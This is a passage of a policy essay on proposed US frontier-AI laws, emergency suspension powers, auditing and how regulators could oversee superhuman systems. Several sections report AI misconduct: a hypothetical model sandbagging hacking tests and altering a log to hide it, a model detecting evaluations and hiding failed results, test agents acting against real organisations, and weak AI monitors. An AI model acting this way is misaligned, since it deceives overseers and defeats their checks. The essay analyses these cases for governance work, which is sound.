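The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and could issue it without warning if the danger was too urgent to wait. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. These orders would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

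The expiry dates stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent through neglect, but they leave little room for delay. If a company asked for a hearing on the tenth day, the Secretary would have until the 40th day to decide the case and the 45th to issue a final order. The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional one was in force, and couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A missed deadline could therefore leave a model that was still dangerous without any order covering it.

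The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition of harm that gives the government its power to act would therefore also limit that power. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Under the bill, officials could still use export controls this way for another reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country, but not to get around the emergency procedure.

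### How the federal bill changed

The June draft and the July bill share most of their structure, but Obernolte and Trahan made large changes in a few weeks:

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Funding in the text | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Fees to cover the cost of registration |
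| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deception by a model | Not on the list of incidents | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophic harm | Need not come from a single incident | Must come from a single incident |
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
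| Registration | None | Yearly statement of ownership and contacts, with a $10,000 daily fine for operating without one |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| State laws | Blocks laws specifically on AI model development, for three years | Blocks duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date |

A large developer couldn't operate a frontier model without registering. Registration is weaker than a licence, though, because the developer only has to file a statement and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse.

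The July bill requires more of the government than the June draft but does less to equip it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, although many of the office's duties are due within 180 days. The June draft would have relied on an existing agency and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale.

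Outside groups mostly considered the July bill an improvement. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill's lack of whistleblower protections and its limits on state law.

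According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, the July bill is meant to override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The bill's text would block laws that impose "new substantive obligations", so California might argue that duties already in force aren't new. A court could read the summary as evidence against that argument. The bill would leave in place state child-safety laws and general laws that don't single out AI developers.

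Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress voted to extend preemption. The July bill blocks fewer state laws but has no time limit. It would remove one of the ways these rules have improved so far, which is states building on each other's laws. New York took California's text and shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois then added independent audits. Under the July bill, a fourth state couldn't fix a fault in the federal reporting rules.

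The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a November 19 announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised that the full text would follow.

### The rival proposals

On the same day, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Legislators can agree that a regulator should have this power more easily than they can agree on how long a blocking order should last or how much proof it should require. The final bill text will have to settle both.

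The duty of care that Stan reported from the Senate talks in September is a different way to keep rules current. Courts usually judge whether a company met its duty of care by what a reasonable company would have done at the time, so the standard can rise as safety methods improve, without anyone amending the law.

But a company may not know what the duty requires until a court rules, which normally happens after someone has been hurt. The senators' proposed power to block unsafe models could work sooner, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. The proposal would also override state AI laws, making it even more important that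 Congress keep its own rules up to date.

### A model that fools its testers

Suppose engineers at one of the largest AI developers are testing how well a new model can hack. The company has used the model only internally. The engineers discover that it deliberately failed tasks it could do and changed a log to hide this, but nobody has been hurt.

The July bill adopts the state laws' rule on reporting deception. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception shouldn't apply here, because the engineers were testing hacking skill. The company would still have to decide whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. It would have a hard time denying that if the hidden skill was good enough to disable a power grid, but it probably wouldn't have to report anything if the model had hidden only an ability to solve puzzles.

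Assuming the company must report, these would be its duties:

| | California | New York, from January 1, 2027 | July FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce, whose reports also go to state attorneys general who opt in |
| Deadline | 15 days, so the Tuesday two weeks later | 72 hours, so Thursday morning | 72 hours, so Thursday morning |
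| What officials could do about the model | Nothing under the frontier law | Nothing under the frontier law | Order a new outside assessment or, if the risk is imminent, suspend the model |

The deadlines assume that the engineers understood what they had found that Monday. If they needed a week to rule out a software fault, the 72-hour periods in New York and under the federal bill might start later, because they begin when the company has reason to believe that an incident occurred. A 24-hour deadline applies if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which seems unlikely while the model remains under the company's control.

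In California and New York, the attorney general could sue the company for failing to report, but the company could keep running the model. The company's next summary of internal risks should mention the deception if its risk assessment covered it.

Under the July bill, the company's licensed auditor would also have to decide whether its last favourable report still held, and would have seven days to tell the government if it didn't. The Secretary could suspend the model only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. If this means that a disaster must be about to happen, a model that cheats on a test doesn't meet the standard, but if the risk itself need only be present, a model that can disable a power grid and has learned to hide that ability might. A court could end up choosing between these readings, but the company would normally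 have to obey a suspension in the meantime, because an emergency order takes effect once the company receives it and a lawsuit doesn't pause it unless the court decides otherwise. Courts generally can't review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one.

Under the June draft, the company might not have had to report the same discovery, because the draft's list of incidents didn't include deception. If the July bill became law and overrode the state reporting duties, the company would report only to the federal government.

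### The case for building capacity early

Radical Optionality holds that governments should build the capacity to deal with advanced AI before they know what they will need it for. Nobody knows whether the first emergency will be a stolen model, an engineered virus or a system that evades control. But a government would want many of the same things in each case, such as staff who understand the technology, secure ways to receive information and a legal power to act quickly. These take too long to set up once an emergency has begun.

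The word "optionality" comes from finance, where an option is a right to do something later without a duty to do it. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year for three years on an AI office, the amount in the June draft, and having the office ready would prevent $30 billion of damage in an emergency. The office is worth its $300 million cost if the chance of such an emergency in those three years is more than 1 per cent.

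Powers have costs even when a government rarely uses them. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that the office would wrongly block a model worth $10 billion to the public, the expected cost would rise by $1 billion. The office would then be justified only if the emergency were more than 4.3 per cent likely. Staff and testing laboratories are a safer investment than a power to ban models, because an official who misreads a test does little damage if they can't ban the model.

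People who disagree about AGI can accept this argument, since someone who doubts AGI will arrive can still want a government able to recognise it. The argument also gives legislators an honest reason to build capacity before anyone can specify what it will be used for. An advocate can make the case for a general AI office without presenting it as a defence against terrorists or telling officials that AI will decide who rules the world.

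Some of this work has begun. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An administration could now close the centre without asking Congress. Virginia has taken a smaller step. After legislators dropped a plan to create licensed auditors, the state directed a commission to study the idea.

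### Vague powers and court challenges

A law written for unknown dangers has to use broad terms, and companies can dispute their meaning. Under the July bill, auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and might cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the auditor puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes, but at 3 per cent the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. No test of today's models can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the result would depend on the auditor's personal judgment. Many people would also be surprised that the law could accept a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster.

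American courts have become more skeptical of broad delegations of power. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and it expects Congress to speak clearly when it lets an agency make a decision of great economic importance. A developer might also argue that an under secretary who writes binding rules must be confirmed by the Senate, whereas the July bill lets the Secretary of Commerce make the appointment. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws with a federal one that might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but kept the preemption clause, nobody would enforce either the state or the federal rules. Congress could reduce that risk by making preemption lapse whenever the federal duties do.

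Chemical regulation shows that a power to ban can be hard to use. A 1976 law let the US Environmental Protection Agency ban chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. Two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The agency didn't use that power to ban another existing chemical until after Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Asbestos was a well-understood danger with thousands of known victims. An official trying to suspend an AI model that had hurt nobody would have much less evidence and, under the July bill, a few weeks to present it.

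### Capture by industry

When rules are flexible, companies have more chances to influence them after the public has stopped paying attention. Under the July bill, developers would write their own safety frameworks and choose their own auditors. Applicants for an auditor's licence would propose the tests they planned to use. Officials would set minimum standards and approve those plans, but might depend on industry experts to understand them.

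Fathom, an AI policy organisation, supports the bill because it would create a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition could produce better tests, but auditors might also compete to be lenient, since the companies they assess would pay them. The bill requires auditors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and government investigators would report on the market every year. But it makes licensed auditors immune from most lawsuits over disasters involving models they assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct. The main penalty for a bad auditor would therefore be losing its licence, so the system depends on officials being willing to revoke licences.

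In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and federal rules that states could exceed.

In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics said it would let technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The July bill already contained a similar limit on emergency orders, so the proposal alone isn't evidence of regulatory capture. A narrow power is also harder for a president to abuse against a company that has displeased the White House.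 But a company that helps define what counts as an emergency gains influence over when the government can act against it.

### Powers that nobody uses

Officials may also have a clear power and never use it. A Secretary of Commerce who suspended a leading American model would anger its users and investors, and might be blamed for helping China. Waiting another week would draw blame less quickly. To counter this, the July bill requires auditors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could still decline to act without explaining the decision to Congress.

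When officials don't use a power, it is hard to tell whether it is succeeding, because companies may be behaving well only because officials could intervene. It would help for officials to rehearse an emergency order with a developer once a year and time how long it takes to identify every copy of a model, cut off access and brief a judge. Congress could also require the Secretary to give a written reason for rejecting an auditor's referral. The Secretary would still make the decision, but legislators would have a record to examine when they next revise the law.

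## Whether harm-based institutions could handle superhuman systems

Rehearsing an emergency order helps only if officials can recognise an emergency. That is harder with a superhuman system, because its testers may no longer understand its work better than it does. Models have already outperformed specialists in some subjects that regulators test, such as virology troubleshooting. But no regulator has yet had to judge a system that outperforms its staff at nearly everything, so the evidence comes from early signs of trouble and the history of other agencies.

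### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative if a system behaves the same way during the test as it would elsewhere. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), who direct the institute, warned that Britain's testers may be losing their assurance that systems do this. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. It also hid failed results from reviewers.

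A model may behave as usual even when it suspects a test. But suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected none of 100 test runs, the misbehavior would almost certainly show up. If it suspects 85 of them, only the other 15 can reveal the misbehavior, and there is about a 21% chance (0.9^15) that none of them will.

The state laws' rule on reporting deception helps a little. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let officials order extra assessments, but more tests of the same kind would add little if the model recognised that those were tests too. Officials would need to see how the model behaves in ordinary work, and no American frontier AI law gives them a right to records of that behaviour.

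### Work inside the company

The most important use of a very capable system may be inside the company that develops it, where customers never see it. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Nobody outside the company has audited these figures.

Officials who receive California's summaries of internal risk assessments can't check them against what happened. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

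METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what voluntary access can and can't do. METR had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could examine it in confidence, which would protect trade secrets without letting the company choose what officials see.

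EU law requires companies to report serious AI incidents, but the definition of a serious incident is unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* records that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. If companies can doubt whether a visible breach counts as a serious incident, they will more easily doubt whether strange behaviour on an internal server does.

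### AI that speeds up AI research

Internal use of AI matters most when a developer uses it to build the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

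AI could speed up AI research without causing progress to keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research progress, and that progress yields still better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he previously believed. The second remains doubtful because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and extra labour may achieve little once computing power runs short. He therefore considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

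A regulator would want to know when a company crosses some threshold in this process, but at present the company sets the threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets it at progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same policy and METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

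California's internal risk summaries could cover automated research, but the state doesn't prescribe any way to measure it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to send the federal government quarterly disclosures about automated research, based on figures an auditor could check, and to report any material change within four business days. Officials would then know roughly how fast a company was moving, but they would still need the power to respond. The July FRONTIER bill would give them that power only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

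### A first failure that nobody can undo

Safety regulators usually learn from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, and airlines fix the same fault in their other aircraft. An AI system that escaped and could prevent people from shutting it down might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. If each new generation of models carried a 5% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one failure in five generations would be about 23%, and a law that became stricter only after the first failure would not reduce that chance.

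That leaves near misses to learn from. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes one of the institute's own, from July 2026. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

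That response is encouraging for cases where agents leave obvious traces. A more capable system might leave fewer, so a response an hour after discovery could be too late. Regulators would need reports of escapes that cause no harm, which the state laws mostly don't require, and shutdown arrangements that work before people agree on what went wrong.

### Using AI to check AI

People can't read everything that a large team of AI agents produces, so companies and regulators will probably use other models to review it. Those models also make mistakes. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. When the institute also showed it the reviewed model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, the figure rose to 51%.

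A second reviewer might help. If two models each miss 19% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 3.6% (0.19 × 0.19) will get past both. But models trained on similar data may miss the same violations, and if they miss exactly the same ones, the second reviewer adds nothing. Officials could measure the overlap by mixing known violations into the material under review, though this works only for kinds of misconduct that people already understand.

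Designing the tests remains difficult for AI as well. METR asked models to invent new evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human judgment is therefore still useful, at least where answers can't be checked automatically.

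The July FRONTIER bill requires officials to revoke an auditor's licence if its methods are obsolete, but someone would first have to establish what counts as a current method. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this gap in OpenAI's governance proposal, which described preemption of state laws in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on, most of which do not exist yet.

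### Comparing the clocks

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. If the trend holds for m months, task length grows by a factor of

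2^(m / 3.6).

Applied to the intervals in AI law, the formula gives:

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Longest early access for the government under Executive Order 14409 | 30 days | 1.2-fold |
| California's usual gap between internal risk summaries | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| Longest gap between auditors' reports under the July FRONTIER bill | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| Illinois's yearly audit, or California's yearly review of definitions | 12 months | 10-fold |
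| RAISE Act, from passage in June 2025 to taking effect | 19 months | 39-fold |
| July FRONTIER bill, from passage in January 2027 to the first auditor contracts, if officials use all their time | 21 months | 57-fold |

These figures are rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the estimates of how long tasks take people, an important source of uncertainty, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would still mean growth of anywhere from 8-fold to 13-fold over a year, and from 28-fold to 58-fold over the RAISE Act's 19 months. The individual time horizons are less certain, because one kind of systematic error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

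The record also suggests that the doubling time of 3.6 months is not constant. The best public models could handle tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is a 27-fold rise in 20 months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a 47-fold rise. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. The trend could slow if computing power runs short, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

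Progress outside software may be slower. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have put the most effort into training. A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't mean a tenfold increase in danger. A 50% success rate may be too low for a company to trust a model with its accounting, while an attacker who can try a thousand times may need a far lower rate.

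Slow lawmaking also damages some rules more than others. Tests of hacking skill and thresholds based on training compute need rewriting each time models improve, but a duty to report stolen model weights doesn't. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend building capacity early. Staffing is another reason to do so, because a legislature can shorten a reporting deadline quickly but can't produce experienced evaluators as fast.

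### Britain's security institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best available example of a public body with a security remit working on loss of control. It began as a government taskforce in April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. From the start, it planned to test for loss of control as well as misuse and effects on society.

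In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Ministers wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This came close to replacing a broad framing with a harm framing.

The institute continued its research on loss of control. Within six months it had published tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission and launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. In November 2026 its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) tasks the institute with proposing international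 standards and describes £500 million in new funding for a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI.

The security work sometimes led directly to evidence about control. The July incident came out of a hacking test, and an agency that tested only for bias would have been much less likely to see it.

But the institute is an imperfect test of the harm framing, because it was founded partly out of fear of AI itself and already employed people who studied loss of control when ministers renamed it. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not among the examples. Research on loss of control can continue under a security remit if the right people are already there, but the British case is poor evidence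 that such a remit would lead anyone to start it.

The institute also relies on companies' goodwill, because it has no legal power to stop them from refusing to submit models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from British testers, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not lose access to OpenAI's models for long.

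### Two older regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration is an example of an agency that grew far beyond its narrow original powers. Those powers came from a 1906 law against adulterated and mislabelled food and medicine, which didn't require companies to show that a drug was safe. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

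In 1938 Congress required companies to provide evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used the 1938 requirement to keep asking for better evidence, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress also required companies to show that their drugs work.

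The Minerals Management Service did not adapt in this way. The Interior Department created it in 1982, mainly to collect what companies owed for oil, gas and minerals from federal land and waters, and it soon took charge of offshore safety too. Companies then moved into much deeper water, where drilling was harder and more dangerous. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. The government broke up the agency, and a presidential commission found that it had lacked the training and engineering experience it needed and that its role in raising revenue had worked against safety.

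Three differences probably mattered more than the agencies' original purposes. Drug companies had to supply the evidence, the Food and Drug Administration employed scientists who could evaluate it, and Congress rewrote the law when the old one failed. The drilling regulator depended on the industry for expertise and had a financial reason to keep oil production going. The federal AI bills would put their new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, so legislators would need to protect its safety staff from that work.

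In both histories, a disaster also killed people before Congress or the government acted. The drug agency could build on its 1937 failure because the damage, though terrible, was limited. One of the hardest parts of regulating a superhuman system is that it could behave better when observed, and even the successful precedent of drug regulation didn't involve that problem.

### What a harm framing can ask for

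Advocates who talk only about bioweapons and cyberattacks can justify many of the tools that officials would want for superhuman systems, including tests, incident reports, protection against theft and skilled public staff. They can justify some oversight of internal use too, since a thief could steal an unreleased model. They have much less reason to ask a company to slow development, because if the danger is a criminal with access to a model, restricting access usually sacrifices less than not building it.

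There is a misuse case for going slower, which is that hospitals and power companies need time to prepare before freely downloadable models catch up. But that argument supports slowing the companies that publish their models at least as much as the leaders, and it loses force once the defences are ready. Three proposals from 2026 go further, and all of them depend on larger stakes:

| | *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Amodei's outline for a law, November | Burnham's call for human control, November |
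|---|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Automated research outruns people's ability to understand or control AI | AI improves itself too fast for safety work to keep up | AI builds itself without human direction |
| Request | US support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing progress | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits and a slower frontier | A G20 agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use |
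| Effect on speed | Creates the means to slow down later | Slows development directly | None stated |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world may need "the option to buy time". They don't ask anyone to use that option yet. A sceptic could object that officials might never use it, or that tools for pacing an entire industry would give governments extensive control over research.

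Anthropic's requests grew during the year. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for published safety frameworks, regular risk reports and independent evaluation. A legislator worried about weapons could support most of these. By September, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The November essay turned this into principles for legislation.

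One of these is a waiting period before a new model can help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If a company produced a new model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would remove about 12% of the time in which the newest model could help build its successor, and a 90-day wait would remove 75%. Staff could still use older models during the wait, so progress would slow by less than these percentages.

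That rule would be hard to explain with a harm-based argument, because no outsider can use the model being held back. Amodei explains it by the danger of full recursive self-improvement. But in the same essay he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Officials who read it will find both a reason for caution and a reason to race, as one would expect from Karnofsky's account of the two frames.

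In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asked why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. The November outline partly meets this objection by proposing binding law, though a leading company would still have written the first draft. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", much as he had described Anthropic's strategy a year earlier.

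Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to take voters' unhappiness about AI seriously but thinks the White House may respond coldly.

Burnham combined the two framings. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he warned a parliamentary committee of a dangerous tipping point and told it that AI had probably helped attackers force some of the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before. The attack was a familiar reason for members of Parliament to act, and the tipping point was a reason to do more than improve passwords.

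Burnham's central principle is that humans must "always retain control over AI systems". Taken literally, it demands more than his four guardrails do. The institute also told him in its letter that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. A government that accepted both the principle and the institute's assessment would have to stop companies from building such systems until someone found a method that worked. Burnham has not asked for that, and a government that thought only about cyberattacks would have little reason to consider it.
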